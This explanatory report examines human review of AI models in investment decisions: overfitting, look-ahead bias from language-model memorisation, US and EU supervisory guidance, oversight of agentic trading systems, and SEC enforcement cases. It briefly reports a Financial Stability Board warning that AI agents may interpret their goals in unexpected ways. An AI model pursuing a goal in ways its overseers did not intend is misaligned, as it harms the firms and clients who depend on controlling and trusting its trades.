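# Human judgement as a check on AI models in investment decisions

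## What do AI models contribute to an investment decision, and how do they fail?

Investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) models to forecast returns, pick stocks and set portfolio weights. At most firms, a portfolio manager or committee checks whether the model's recommendations fit financial theory, what market prices already imply and their own experience before approving, changing or blocking the trade. Supervisors and professional bodies expect this kind of review. The evidence on whether it saves money is mixed, and much depends on whether the reviewer has information the model lacks and how freely the reviewer may overrule it.

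Human review should limit *model risk*, the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. An *overlay* is any human adjustment of a model's output before the firm acts on it, such as halving every position the model proposes in bank stocks. *Override* is the narrower term for a single decision in which a person replaces or blocks the model's recommendation, such as refusing to buy one particular bank's stock.

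### From data to order

A fund that revises its holdings of large US stocks once a month might use a model to forecast each stock's return over the coming month from past prices, company accounts, news and regulatory filings. An optimiser then decides how much of the portfolio to put in each stock, balancing the forecasts against the risk that the stocks fall together. A person reviews the proposed portfolio, and a trader or an execution program sends the orders. Errors tend to grow along this chain because the optimiser puts the most money where the forecasts are highest, and those forecasts are more likely than the others to be too high.

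AI can contribute to an investment decision at several points, including forecasting returns. Machine-learning models for this task use numerical characteristics of companies, such as share price relative to book value, to fit a statistical rule that links them to later returns. Blitz, Hoogteijling and colleagues (2023), in *How can machine learning advance quantitative asset management?*, see the main attraction of machine learning as its ability to capture relationships that a straight-line regression misses. In their stylised example, a regression of returns on dividend yield finds no relationship across all companies because many pay no dividend, but among those that do, a higher yield goes with a higher return.

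Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT, work on documents instead. They score a headline as good or bad news, or extract guidance from an earnings call, and the result becomes one more input to the forecast. A trading agent is a program that puts prices, news and the current portfolio into a prompt, asks a language model for orders and sends those orders to a broker.

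*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (Caner, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines these parts. One language model screens the S&P 500 by company size, book-to-market ratio and twelve-month price momentum, while another scores each month's news. The system keeps only the stocks on which both agree, about 20 on average, and a conventional statistical method then sets their weights in the portfolio.

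### How widely firms use AI in 2026

The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February 2026. According to its *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026), 55% had integrated AI into at least one investment process, 27% were running a pilot and 18% had done neither. Mercer asked about tasks rather than techniques, so the survey has no separate figures for machine-learning forecasts, document readers and agents, but the answers suggest that some are more common than others. Some 68% used AI as a partner that supplies insight and analysis, while only 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, which draws on the same survey, lists research, processing unstructured data and generating signals as the most common uses. Far fewer managers used AI for portfolio construction or trade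 execution.

An earlier Mercer survey from 2024 found much the same division of labour. Money Management's *‘How, not if’ for AI usage by fund managers* reported that more than half of the teams that used AI said its analysis informed their final decisions without determining them, and a fifth said it proposed decisions they could override.

Few funds let AI make the investment decision. One is an exchange-traded fund that the company Ai Funds launched in the summer of 2026, in which an in-house agent chooses the holdings, as described in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*. Even where people keep control, the financial benefit of AI is still hard to find. In the February survey, which relied on managers' own accounts, 8% of firms reported a measurable improvement in returns, while 69% reported greater operational efficiency.

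### How to read a performance figure

Firms judge an investment rule first by a *backtest*, a test on past data. A result is *out-of-sample* when it comes from data that played no part in building the model. *Alpha* is return beyond what the risks taken, or a benchmark, would explain. The simplest way to estimate it is a regression:

R_s − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

Here R_s is the strategy's return, R_m the market's and R_f the risk-free rate. Beta (β) measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market, alpha (α) is the average return left over, and ε is noise. A fund with a beta of one that gains 20% when the market gains 20% has no alpha.

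The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that return. Ranking signals by this ratio can reverse their order by return alone. Blitz and colleagues compare a signal that earns an alpha of 3% with 6% volatility, a ratio of 0.5, with one that earns 2% with 2% volatility, a ratio of 1.0. A model trained only to forecast returns accurately may rank the first signal higher.

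Return forecasts are usually judged by their out-of-sample R². *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) defines this as the proportion by which a model reduces squared forecast error compared with predicting the historical average. A perfect model scores 1, and one that only matches the average scores 0. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) reports a score of 0.041 for its own adaptive method on the monthly returns of 17 US industry portfolios, which means the method removed about 4% of the squared error. Single stocks should be harder to predict, since an industry portfolio averages away much of the news that affects one company.

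Model errors are hard to see when so little is predictable. A good model is wrong nearly as often as a useless one, so a bad month is almost no help in telling which one a firm has.

### Overfitting to short and noisy histories

*Overfitting* means fitting a model to chance patterns in past data that will not recur. Financial models are prone to it because independent returns are scarce. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, point out that this scarcity limits what a model can learn, however many satellite images or news articles the firm buys as predictors. A currency or a commodity has a few hundred monthly observations. Single stocks have a few hundred thousand, but these are far from independent because stocks tend to move together. Among 100 widely studied stock portfolios, the average pairwise correlation is 71%, and three common factors account for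 at least 80% of their joint movement. Investors have to wait for more returns, unlike an image-recognition firm, which can collect more pictures when it needs more data.

Selection makes the problem worse, because a researcher who tries many rules, stocks or periods and reports the best will find something that looks profitable. Li, Kim and colleagues suspected that this explained the striking results of early language-model traders. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) re-examined two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, whose developers had tested them for six months on five and six stocks respectively. FinMem's developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares. When Li and colleagues reran the test over the same months, they got 0.93 with one version of the underlying model and 0.40 with another.

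They then extended the test to 2004–2024 and drew stocks at random from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the exchange. Across 91 stocks, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.315 for buying and holding, 0.094 for FinAgent and −0.253 for FinMem. FinAgent had an alpha of 6.6% a year among stocks with strong recent returns, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.35). The underlying models had probably been trained on text about much of the period, which should have inflated the agents' results.

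Those agents ran on models of the GPT-4o generation. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) repeated the exercise in November 2026 with six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, over the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha. That alone is weak evidence, because one year of returns is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14% would have counted as significant. The average alpha across all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' trades also did no better than the same trades with each stock replaced by a random one from the same sector on the same day. Wang also ran agents that differed only in their random seed, and their returns ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one impressive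 backtest is weak evidence of an agent's skill.

Wang tested small and mid-size models, but larger ones have done no better so far in live contests. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* covers Alpha Arena, in which eight leading systems traded US technology stocks in four two-week competitions. Together they lost about a third of their capital, and 6 of the 32 results were profitable. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) examined 3,505 accounts in which agents traded cryptocurrencies with their users' own money for 21 days, and found no skill at predicting the direction of prices. Two or three weeks is too short a period to show much about whether a model trades well or badly.

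Caner and colleagues report the opposite. Their system had a Sharpe ratio of 1.09 between October 2021 and April 2024, against 0.27 for the S&P 500. But they chose its combination of weighting method and objective by comparing Sharpe ratios over the same period. Their best portfolio without any AI screening also returned 18.0% with a variance of 0.0319, which gives a ratio of about 1.01, so the language models contributed little of the gain over the index.

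### A change in market conditions

A model can capture a real pattern and still fail when the pattern ends, and competition alone is enough to end it. Israel and colleagues explain that traders who can predict a price rise buy until the price has risen, which removes the predictability. Blitz and colleagues cite a deep-learning strategy based on past prices whose excess returns had vanished by 2010, after which its profit net of trading costs fluctuated around zero.

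Economic shocks have the same effect, but faster. The forecasting method that scored 0.041 over its full test period scored −0.019 in the recession of 1990, when the historical average would have been more accurate. Li and colleagues found that FinAgent trailed buying and holding both in years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20% (a Sharpe ratio of 0.12 against 0.61) and in years when it fell by that much (−0.38 against −0.28). In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the low on 23 March and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the rebound was over. Human investors have often made the same mistake, so a human reviewer might not have helped much.

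### Look-ahead bias

*Look-ahead bias* is the inflation of a test result because the model had information from after the date it was predicting. Its old form is a data error. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings headlines and sells short after bad ones. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, evening headlines counted towards that afternoon's closing price, and the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When each headline was timed to the minute and the trade was placed at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

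Language models add a form of look-ahead bias that cleaning the test data cannot remove, because their training data already includes later events. A model trained in 2024, for example, has been trained on text about what happened to share prices in 2020. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and instructed it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For the few quarters after its training data actually ended, in October 2023, accuracy fell to 40%. Hiding names did not help much either. The model still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time from earnings calls with company names, dates and figures removed.

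The size of the distortion varies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model put the probability of "up" at 0.9999. Across their sample, the model's reading of headlines appeared about 32% better at predicting the next day's return when such recall was one standard deviation stronger. The effect disappeared for dates after the training data ended. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models trained only on text from before each test date with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio of one portfolio from 3.20 to 3.65 and of another from 0.86 to 1.46. Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025), in *AI's predictable memory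 in financial analysis*, found the bias negligible for smaller models and for finer-grained data, so the Kodak example is probably an extreme case.

Newer models still have this problem. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked stocks' monthly moves in 2022 with a correlation of 0.69 to the actual moves. For the period after its training cutoff, Wang measured a correlation of 0.25, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers are working on remedies. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026), for example, proposes a method for suppressing recall. Losses from the bias come after the test, when a firm invests based on a record that the model cannot repeat.

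### Use outside the intended purpose

A sound model can also lose money when it is used for the wrong purpose. Most return-forecasting models are trained on one-month returns, and Blitz and colleagues note that these models therefore rely on short-lived signals that require a lot of trading. A pension fund that adjusts its holdings once a year would be relying on forecasts that were long out of date. Retraining the model on yearly returns is not an easy fix, because ten years of data contain 120 separate months but only ten separate years.

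High-frequency traders have far more data and can support much richer models, but Israel and colleagues observe that they profit only on small trades. A large investor that followed the same signals would move prices against itself.

### What a person could notice

Misuse is the easiest failure to spot. A reviewer can tell that a one-month forecast is being used for a one-year decision just by checking a record of what the developers built the model to do, without needing a view on the market.

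A person can in principle see a change in market conditions, and may have an advantage over a model when the change involves something with no counterpart in the training data, such as a new law or a pending merger. But it is hard to tell a lasting change from ordinary bad luck while it is happening, because a forecast that explains 4% of returns would be wrong much of the time even if conditions had not changed.

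Reviewers can seldom detect overfitting from a single recommendation. An absurd rule, such as picking stocks by the letters of their ticker symbols, can be a sign of it. Otherwise, reviewers need to check the research record for how many variants the developers tried and how much data they held back. Reviewers can't detect look-ahead bias from a live forecast, however experienced they are, but even a novice could find it by comparing the dates of the backtest with the date the model's training data ends.

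## Who expects people to check the models, and why?

Banking supervisors have set out the most detailed expectations. US banking regulators rewrote theirs on 17 April 2026, and the new text puts less weight on financial theory and expert judgement than the old one. Most asset managers are not banks, so it does not cover them. Securities regulators hold them to broader duties, mainly to act in clients' interests and to keep control of the tools they use.

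### US bank guidance in 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. Together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, they replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to models that support a significant line of business. At a large bank, that could easily include the fund management arm.

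SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A neural network that forecasts returns qualifies, but a spreadsheet that adds up positions does not, and neither does a fixed rule with no theory behind it, such as software that blocks any holding above 5% of the fund. The 2011 definition, in SR 11-7, was wider. It did not include the word "complex", and it covered methods that relied partly or wholly on expert judgement, as long as they produced a number. An analyst's scorecard for ranking companies was therefore a model under SR 11-7 but may not be one now.

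Both texts rely on *effective challenge*, which means critical review of a model by people with the expertise and independence to judge it and the influence to get it changed. All three matter because someone without statistical training may not recognise an overfitted model, its developer has a reason to defend it, and a junior analyst may find a fault but be unable to get it fixed.

A portfolio manager who approves a model's trades does not automatically meet these conditions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an output that favours them. Users may also conclude that a model is safe because its recent results were good. The agencies therefore wanted people with no stake in the outcome to do most of the validation, the formal testing of whether a model performs as expected. SR 26-2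 still asks for independence, but it omits the warning about users, and its standard for validation is the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' place in the organisation.

### Less theory, less intuition

Validation includes checking *conceptual soundness*, or whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. In 2011 this was largely a matter of theory. The agencies wanted published research and sound industry practice to support a model's design and logic, and they called comparison with alternative theories a fundamental part of modelling. A bank whose model bought stocks after a run of high returns would have had to explain why high returns should continue, and to consider rival explanations.

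In the 2026 version, the Federal Reserve and its partners say that evaluating a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others. An interpretability measure estimates how much each input contributed to a forecast, for example that recent price moves account for most of a buy recommendation. Benchmarking compares the model's output with that of another model, such as a plain regression on the same data. The change suits machine learning, where developers often start from the data and have no theory to document. But neither substitute explains why a pattern should continue, as theory was supposed to do. An interpretability measure can show that a forecast depends on momentum without giving any reason to expect momentum to remain profitable.

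Another limit of benchmarking, according to SR 11-7, is that a benchmark is only an alternative prediction. A gap between the two models therefore does not show which is wrong, and close agreement can give false comfort. Two forecasting models trained on the same thirty years of returns may agree because they have learned the same chance pattern.

SR 26-2 also gives expert judgement a smaller role than SR 11-7 did. Under SR 11-7, banks comparing a model's forecasts with what happened could use experts to "check the intuition behind the outcomes" and confirm that the results made sense. SR 26-2 drops that passage but keeps, almost word for word, the one next to it, which recommends statistical tests of the outcomes when a model itself relies on expert judgement. SR 26-2 still asks reviewers to consider whether results are reasonable, and it welcomes questions from business managers when an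 output is unexpected.

### What to do when the model looks wrong

Neither text treats validation as sufficient. Material risk can remain after rigorous testing, so the Federal Reserve and its partners advise users to supplement a model's output with other analysis and information. For an investment firm, this is the closest SR 26-2 comes to recommending that someone compare a forecast with market prices or a separate analyst's view, though the agencies do not prescribe any particular comparison.

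If monitoring shows that a model no longer performs as expected, SR 26-2 lists three possible responses: an overlay, an adjustment to the model, or redevelopment. An overlay is the quickest. A firm that sees its forecasts deteriorate in a falling market can halve every proposed position the same afternoon, whereas rebuilding the model might take months. The full text, reprinted as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, adds that comparing forecasts with outcomes can help support an overlay for a model bought from an outside supplier. UK bank supervisors have separate rules for such adjustments.

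SR 11-7 told banks to record each case in which users ignored, altered or reversed a model's output, evaluate the reasons, and track how the overrides performed. It said that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, was often a sign that the model needed rebuilding. SR 26-2 omits this passage, which was the part of the old guidance most directly useful to a firm that wants to know whether its people improve on its models.

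The 2011 text also warned that an adjustment that looks cautious may not reduce risk. Its example was a bank that picks an extreme value from a model's range of possible outcomes, which doesn't protect the bank if the range itself is wrong. Similarly, halving a short position in airlines looks prudent but leaves a fund more exposed to a fall in travel if that position was there to offset a long position in hotels.

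### How binding the guidance is

Banks have considerable freedom to depart from this guidance. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. The 2011 text was also guidance, but its tone was firmer. Almost every page set out what banks "should" do, including reviewing each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 mostly describes what "sound practice" involves and lets banks decide how often to review their models.

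A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that both are novel and changing fast. Other forms of AI remain covered, so the guidance can apply to only part of an investment process. If a bank ran the system built by Caner and colleagues, for instance, the guidance would apply to the statistical method that sets the weights but not to the language models that choose the stocks.

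The agencies still expect banks to check such tools, using controls determined by each bank's general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced the agencies' plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. Two weeks later Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for an assessment of whether its guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

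### Generative AI and agents

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework focuses on generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements.

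Examiners are to give more weight to what a system can do, and how easily someone can reverse its actions, than to how sophisticated it is. A simple agent with permission to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a language model that summarises earnings calls for an analyst needs lighter controls than an agent that sends orders to a broker.

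The OCC is more specific than SR 26-2 about the person doing the checking. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes a human *in the loop*, who approves an action before the system carries it out, from a human *on the loop*, who monitors the system as it acts and can step in. In both cases the reviewer may need expertise, information, enough time, and the authority to reject, modify or halt the action. Large volumes of approvals can make the review ineffective. A manager with 400 proposed trades and twenty minutes before the market opens has three seconds for each, which is too little time to review them.

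The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, published twelve recommended practices for adopting AI on 15 October 2026. It recommends closer human oversight for more important and riskier uses, and says oversight should also reflect how autonomous and complex the system is and how far people can explain its workings. Firms should define in advance when an agent must ask for approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). For example, an investment firm might require approval for any order above a certain size, or in any stock the agent has not traded before.

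The Financial Stability Board withdrew advice in an earlier draft that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A manager who has spent twenty years reviewing junior traders' work knows the mistakes they make, but an agent's mistakes may be different.

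US regulators have begun asking banks, among other things, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how the bank would shut down an autonomous system. Sources described these questions to Reuters in a story carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### What applies to asset managers

Few of these texts bind an independent fund manager. In the European Union, the closest equivalent is a statement from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). It covers firms that provide investment services to retail clients, including advice and individual portfolio management. It interprets duties those firms already have under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services.

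ESMA warns that firms and clients may rely too much on AI and neglect human judgement, which it considers particularly dangerous in complex and unpredictable markets where AI may forecast badly. It expects a firm's managers to understand how the firm uses AI, and expects the firm to check input data, test the system under extreme market conditions, monitor results and record how AI contributed to decisions. These expectations also apply when staff consult a public chatbot without telling anyone. ESMA does not ask for a person to approve every trade, but it holds the firm's management body responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

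The EU's AI Act goes further and makes human oversight a legal requirement, but not for most investment decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard an output and stop the system. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not forecasting returns or choosing stocks. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

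Coverage is patchy elsewhere. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of securities regulators, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets in March 2025. The report surveyed practices and concerns and listed over-reliance on AI and insufficient oversight among the risks, but it set no standard.

Canada's federal supervisor, OSFI, issued its final model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. Unlike the US agencies, OSFI included AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. But E-23 applies to federally regulated institutions such as banks and insurers, while provincial regulators oversee most independent portfolio managers. Quebec's financial regulator, the AMF, published a draft AI guideline in July 2025, also for insurers, deposit-takers and trust companies. By contrast, the Monetary Authority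 of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines in November 2025 for all financial institutions, including fund managers.

Professional standards apply to individuals, whatever kind of firm employs them. The CFA Institute, the main professional body for investment analysts, requires its members to have a reasonable and adequate basis for any recommendation or investment action. A model's recommendation alone would not meet that standard. Members who rely on a quantitative model must understand its assumptions and limitations, though not every technical detail. The institute's research foundation has also published Joseph Simonian's practical guide to validating investment models.

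### When people are the problem

Two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforcement cases show what can go wrong even when someone at the firm knows about a fault.

AXA Rosenberg managed money with a quantitative model that chose stocks and controlled risk. In 2007 a coding error disabled one of the model's key components for managing risk. An employee found the error in June 2009. According to the SEC, a senior figure told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it straight away. The firm blamed market volatility for the model's poor performance before telling clients about the error in April 2010. The error affected more than 600 client portfolios and caused about $217 million in losses. In February 2011 the firm agreed to repay that sum and pay a $25 million penalty. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, later paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities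 industry.

Employees at the hedge fund manager Two Sigma had recognised by March 2019 that some of the firm's investment models had vulnerabilities that could hurt clients' returns. The firm did not address the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and in January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC also objected to separation agreements that required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. Such terms could discourage the people most likely to know about a faulty model from reporting it.

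Both firms had someone who could see the fault. The AXA Rosenberg employee had the expertise to find the error but not the standing to get it corrected. People at Two Sigma knew about the problem for more than four years, and the unauthorised changes were themselves human interventions that nobody reviewed. Requiring a portfolio manager to look over each day's trades would probably not have caught either fault, because the trades did not look absurd. Restrictions on who can change a live model, and a way to report errors that bypasses the people responsible for them, would have had a better chance.

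Two cases cannot show how common such failures are, because errors that a firm's reviewers catch and quietly correct do not appear in SEC enforcement orders.

### Accuracy and responsibility

Supervisors and professional bodies give four main reasons for human review. These reasons justify different things, and evidence about returns is relevant to only some of them.

One reason for having people check models is that thin data can make the models inaccurate. SR 26-2 counts data constraints among the sources of a model's inherent risk, and SR 11-7 required a bank that lacked the data to validate a model to compensate with other controls. The implied argument is that a person can supply what a short history of returns cannot, such as an economic reason for a pattern. This is plausible, but people also learn from short histories, since even a manager with a thirty-year career has lived through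 only a handful of recessions.

Another argument about accuracy is that markets change. ESMA makes this argument when it warns about unpredictable markets, and the US agencies do when they ask banks to monitor models as conditions change. The argument depends on people noticing a change sooner than the model does, or responding to it better. A firm could test this by comparing the portfolio its managers approved with the one the model proposed.

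Opacity is a concern for both results and accountability. ESMA points out that a strategy that is performing badly is harder to adjust when nobody can explain the model's decisions. It also observes that staff at every level, from control functions to senior management, may be unable to understand such a system. That would be a problem even if the system made money, because managers cannot properly answer for decisions they do not understand.

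Accountability to clients is one reason for people to check the models. A client who loses savings is entitled to an explanation and perhaps compensation, and a model can provide neither. Because this reason rests only on responsibility, it would be just as strong if forecasts improved or if human overrides were proven to reduce returns.

The accuracy claims could be false, and the official texts offer little evidence for them. The US agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback. ESMA cites research for another of its concerns, that language models invent facts. But the finding it quotes, that ChatGPT did this in about 19.5% of its responses, dates from May 2023 and describes a system several generations old. Some critics argue that oversight rules create false comfort by assuming that reviewers will notice errors.

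If the accuracy claims are wrong, a firm can still meet the demand for responsibility without letting managers revise individual trades. It can name a person who is responsible for the model, make sure that person understands its purpose and limits, and give them the power to shut it down.

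## Does a check against financial theory catch bad models?

A check against financial theory catches models whose rules make no economic sense. It helps much less in separating good rules from bad ones when all of them sound reasonable. In the most direct test, stock-picking rules that academics had justified in peer-reviewed journals held up about as well afterwards as rules a computer had found by searching company accounts. US bank supervisors gave theory a smaller place in SR 26-2, but guides for fund managers still recommend checking models against it.

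### Reasons first, tests second

In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) begin their seven-part checklist for investment research by asking whether the model has a solid economic foundation and whether that foundation existed before the research began.

The developer therefore starts by writing down why the return should exist. One possible reason is risk, since investors may demand a higher return for holding stocks that fall hardest in a recession. Another is error, as when investors react too slowly to good news. An explanation based on error must also explain why better-informed traders have not already corrected the price. Often the stocks are too small for a large fund to buy or too expensive to sell short, obstacles that economists call *limits to arbitrage*.

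The developer next works out what else should be true if the explanation is right. Take a model that buys companies whose profits have just beaten analysts' forecasts. If it works because investors are slow to react, the extra return should arrive in the weeks after the announcement and then stop, and it should be larger for companies that few analysts follow. If it works because these companies are risky, they should do badly in recessions, and the return should persist after it becomes widely known. The developer then tests these predictions, preferably on data not used to build the model. If the return arrived six months late and was just as large for the most heavily researched companies, that would be evidence against slow reaction, however good the backtest.

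*Investment Model Validation* (Simonian, 2024) recommends asking which market inefficiency a model exploits, whether it is the one the developers intended, and how much of the performance comes from it. Theory also provides a benchmark for the answer, since the usual regression for alpha is based on the capital asset pricing model, in which stocks' expected returns differ only because their betas differ.

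Later models add other common sources of return, called *factors*. The version Simonian describes adds the return of small companies over large ones, of cheap stocks over expensive ones, and of recent winners over recent losers. A validator can regress an AI model's returns on these factors to see how much they leave unexplained. An AI system that supposedly detects confidence in executives' language may turn out to be buying last year's winners, which a fund can do far more cheaply without AI.

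This regression shows when a model is following a familiar strategy, but not whether the remaining alpha comes from skill or luck. Simonian treats that alpha as evidence that the model adds value, but an overfitted model also has alpha left over, at least in the backtest.

Simonian's standard is also lenient. A model need not agree fully with any theory, though Simonian thinks an effective one would rarely conflict entirely with basic economic intuition. Theories of market behaviour also conflict with each other. Buying recent winners fits the theory that investors react too slowly, and buying recent losers fits the theory that they overreact, so a reviewer who accepts both theories has no grounds for rejecting either model. The check is strict only if the developer must name the theory and the direction of the trade in advance.

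### A strategy made of letters

Arnott and colleagues use a real backtest to show the danger of doing without theory. The strategy bought some US stocks, sold others short and earned an alpha of nearly 6% a year. Its rule came from New York Stock Exchange data for 1963 to 1988, and it did even better from 1989 to 2015. It gained nearly 50% during the financial crisis and had no significant correlation with the market or the usual factors. It also replaced less than 10% of its holdings each year, so trading costs would have been negligible.

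The strategy bought every company with S as the third letter of its ticker symbol and sold short every company with U in that position.

A long enough search will nearly always turn up something like this. There are 26 × 25 = 650 ways to buy one letter and sell another, or 1,950 across the first three positions in the symbol. Researchers usually call a return significant if its t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, is above 2. Even if all 1,950 strategies are worthless, about 2.3% of them, or 44, should pass that test by luck in the first 25 years, and about one of those 44 should pass it again in the second 25 years. Tuck School of Business' *Finance Questions, Answered* describes a similar demonstration that Juhani Linnainmaa gives finance students, in which about 500 out of 10,000 nonsense trading rules always seem to beat the market.

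Holding back half of the data protects a firm from bad models only if it tries very few strategies on that half. Arnott and colleagues regard live trading as the only true out-of-sample test, because researchers have lived through the held-back years and know what happened in them.

A fund that invests by letter is easy to reject because no client would buy it. A harder case comes from a search by Chordia, Goyal and Saretto, which Arnott and colleagues also discuss. The search tested 2.1 million strategies built from company accounts, using a stricter threshold for statistical significance to allow for the number of attempts. Seventeen strategies passed. One of them ranked companies by long-term debt issued minus redeemable preferred stock, divided by the rent they had committed to pay four years later. Its statistical significance nearly met the standard that physicists applied to the Higgs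 boson.

Arnott and colleagues would reject all 17 for having little or no economic foundation. They do not report how the 17 performed afterwards, so the example shows how the theory check works but not whether rejecting them was right.

The value of the check depends on how often ideas with a theory behind them turn out to be real. Suppose a share p of the ideas under test really work, a working idea passes the backtest with probability w, and a worthless one passes with probability a. The chance that an idea which passes is real is then:

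P(real | passes) = pw / [pw + (1 − p)a]

If a real idea has a 50% chance of passing the test (w) and a false one has a 2.5% chance (a), then an idea that passes has a 17% chance of being real when 1% of the pool is real. Checking ideas against theory first improves that chance only if it raises the share of real ideas in the pool. If the share rises to 20%, for example, the chance becomes 83%.

### Why a later story gives no protection

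Suppose a model finds that companies with fast-growing inventories go on to earn low returns. A reviewer can explain that unsold goods are an early sign of weak demand. But if the model had found high returns, the reviewer could have explained that managers stock up when they expect strong sales. Because the reviewer could have explained either result, the explanation is no evidence that the result is real. Arnott and colleagues make the same objection and say it is almost always a mistake to add the economic rationale after mining the data.

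Language models can produce theoretical explanations for an investment signal with almost no effort. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) searched more than 30,000 potential signals in accounting data and kept 95 that passed a demanding set of tests. They then had language models write several complete academic papers about each signal, each with a different explanation of the same return. One explanation was based on news spreading slowly among investors, another on companies' production decisions and another on households' consumption. They noted in their 2025 working paper that the models had cited some literature that did not exist. An investment committee that asks an AI system to justify its own recommendation should expect a persuasive answer every time and will learn little from it.

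There is still a good argument for looking at the data before theorising. The Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, sets it out in a simple model. Each idea has a true quality μ, but researchers see only a noisy measurement of it:

μ̂ = μ + ε

In the simplest case, a researcher who commits to a theory first is picking at random among the ideas that fit it. The measurement is then unbiased, but the idea is only average. A researcher who looks at the measurements first can pick the idea with the best one. Chen simulates 100 ideas whose true quality and measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking idea should have a measured quality of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. The backtest overstates the idea's quality by a factor of about two, but the idea is still far better than a random one, whose true quality averages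 zero.

All of that gain comes from the search, not from the researcher's explanation of why the best model works. A firm that uses this method can still find good models, provided it expects live returns to be much lower than backtested returns.

Committing first also helps in Chen's model by revealing whose theories can predict anything. In another of Chen's simulations, half of all theories can pick out the two best ideas out of 100, and the noise is twice as large as the true differences between ideas. The published ideas are then better when theorists have to commit first. So the disagreement is about whether theories that good are common in finance, and Chen believes they are rare.

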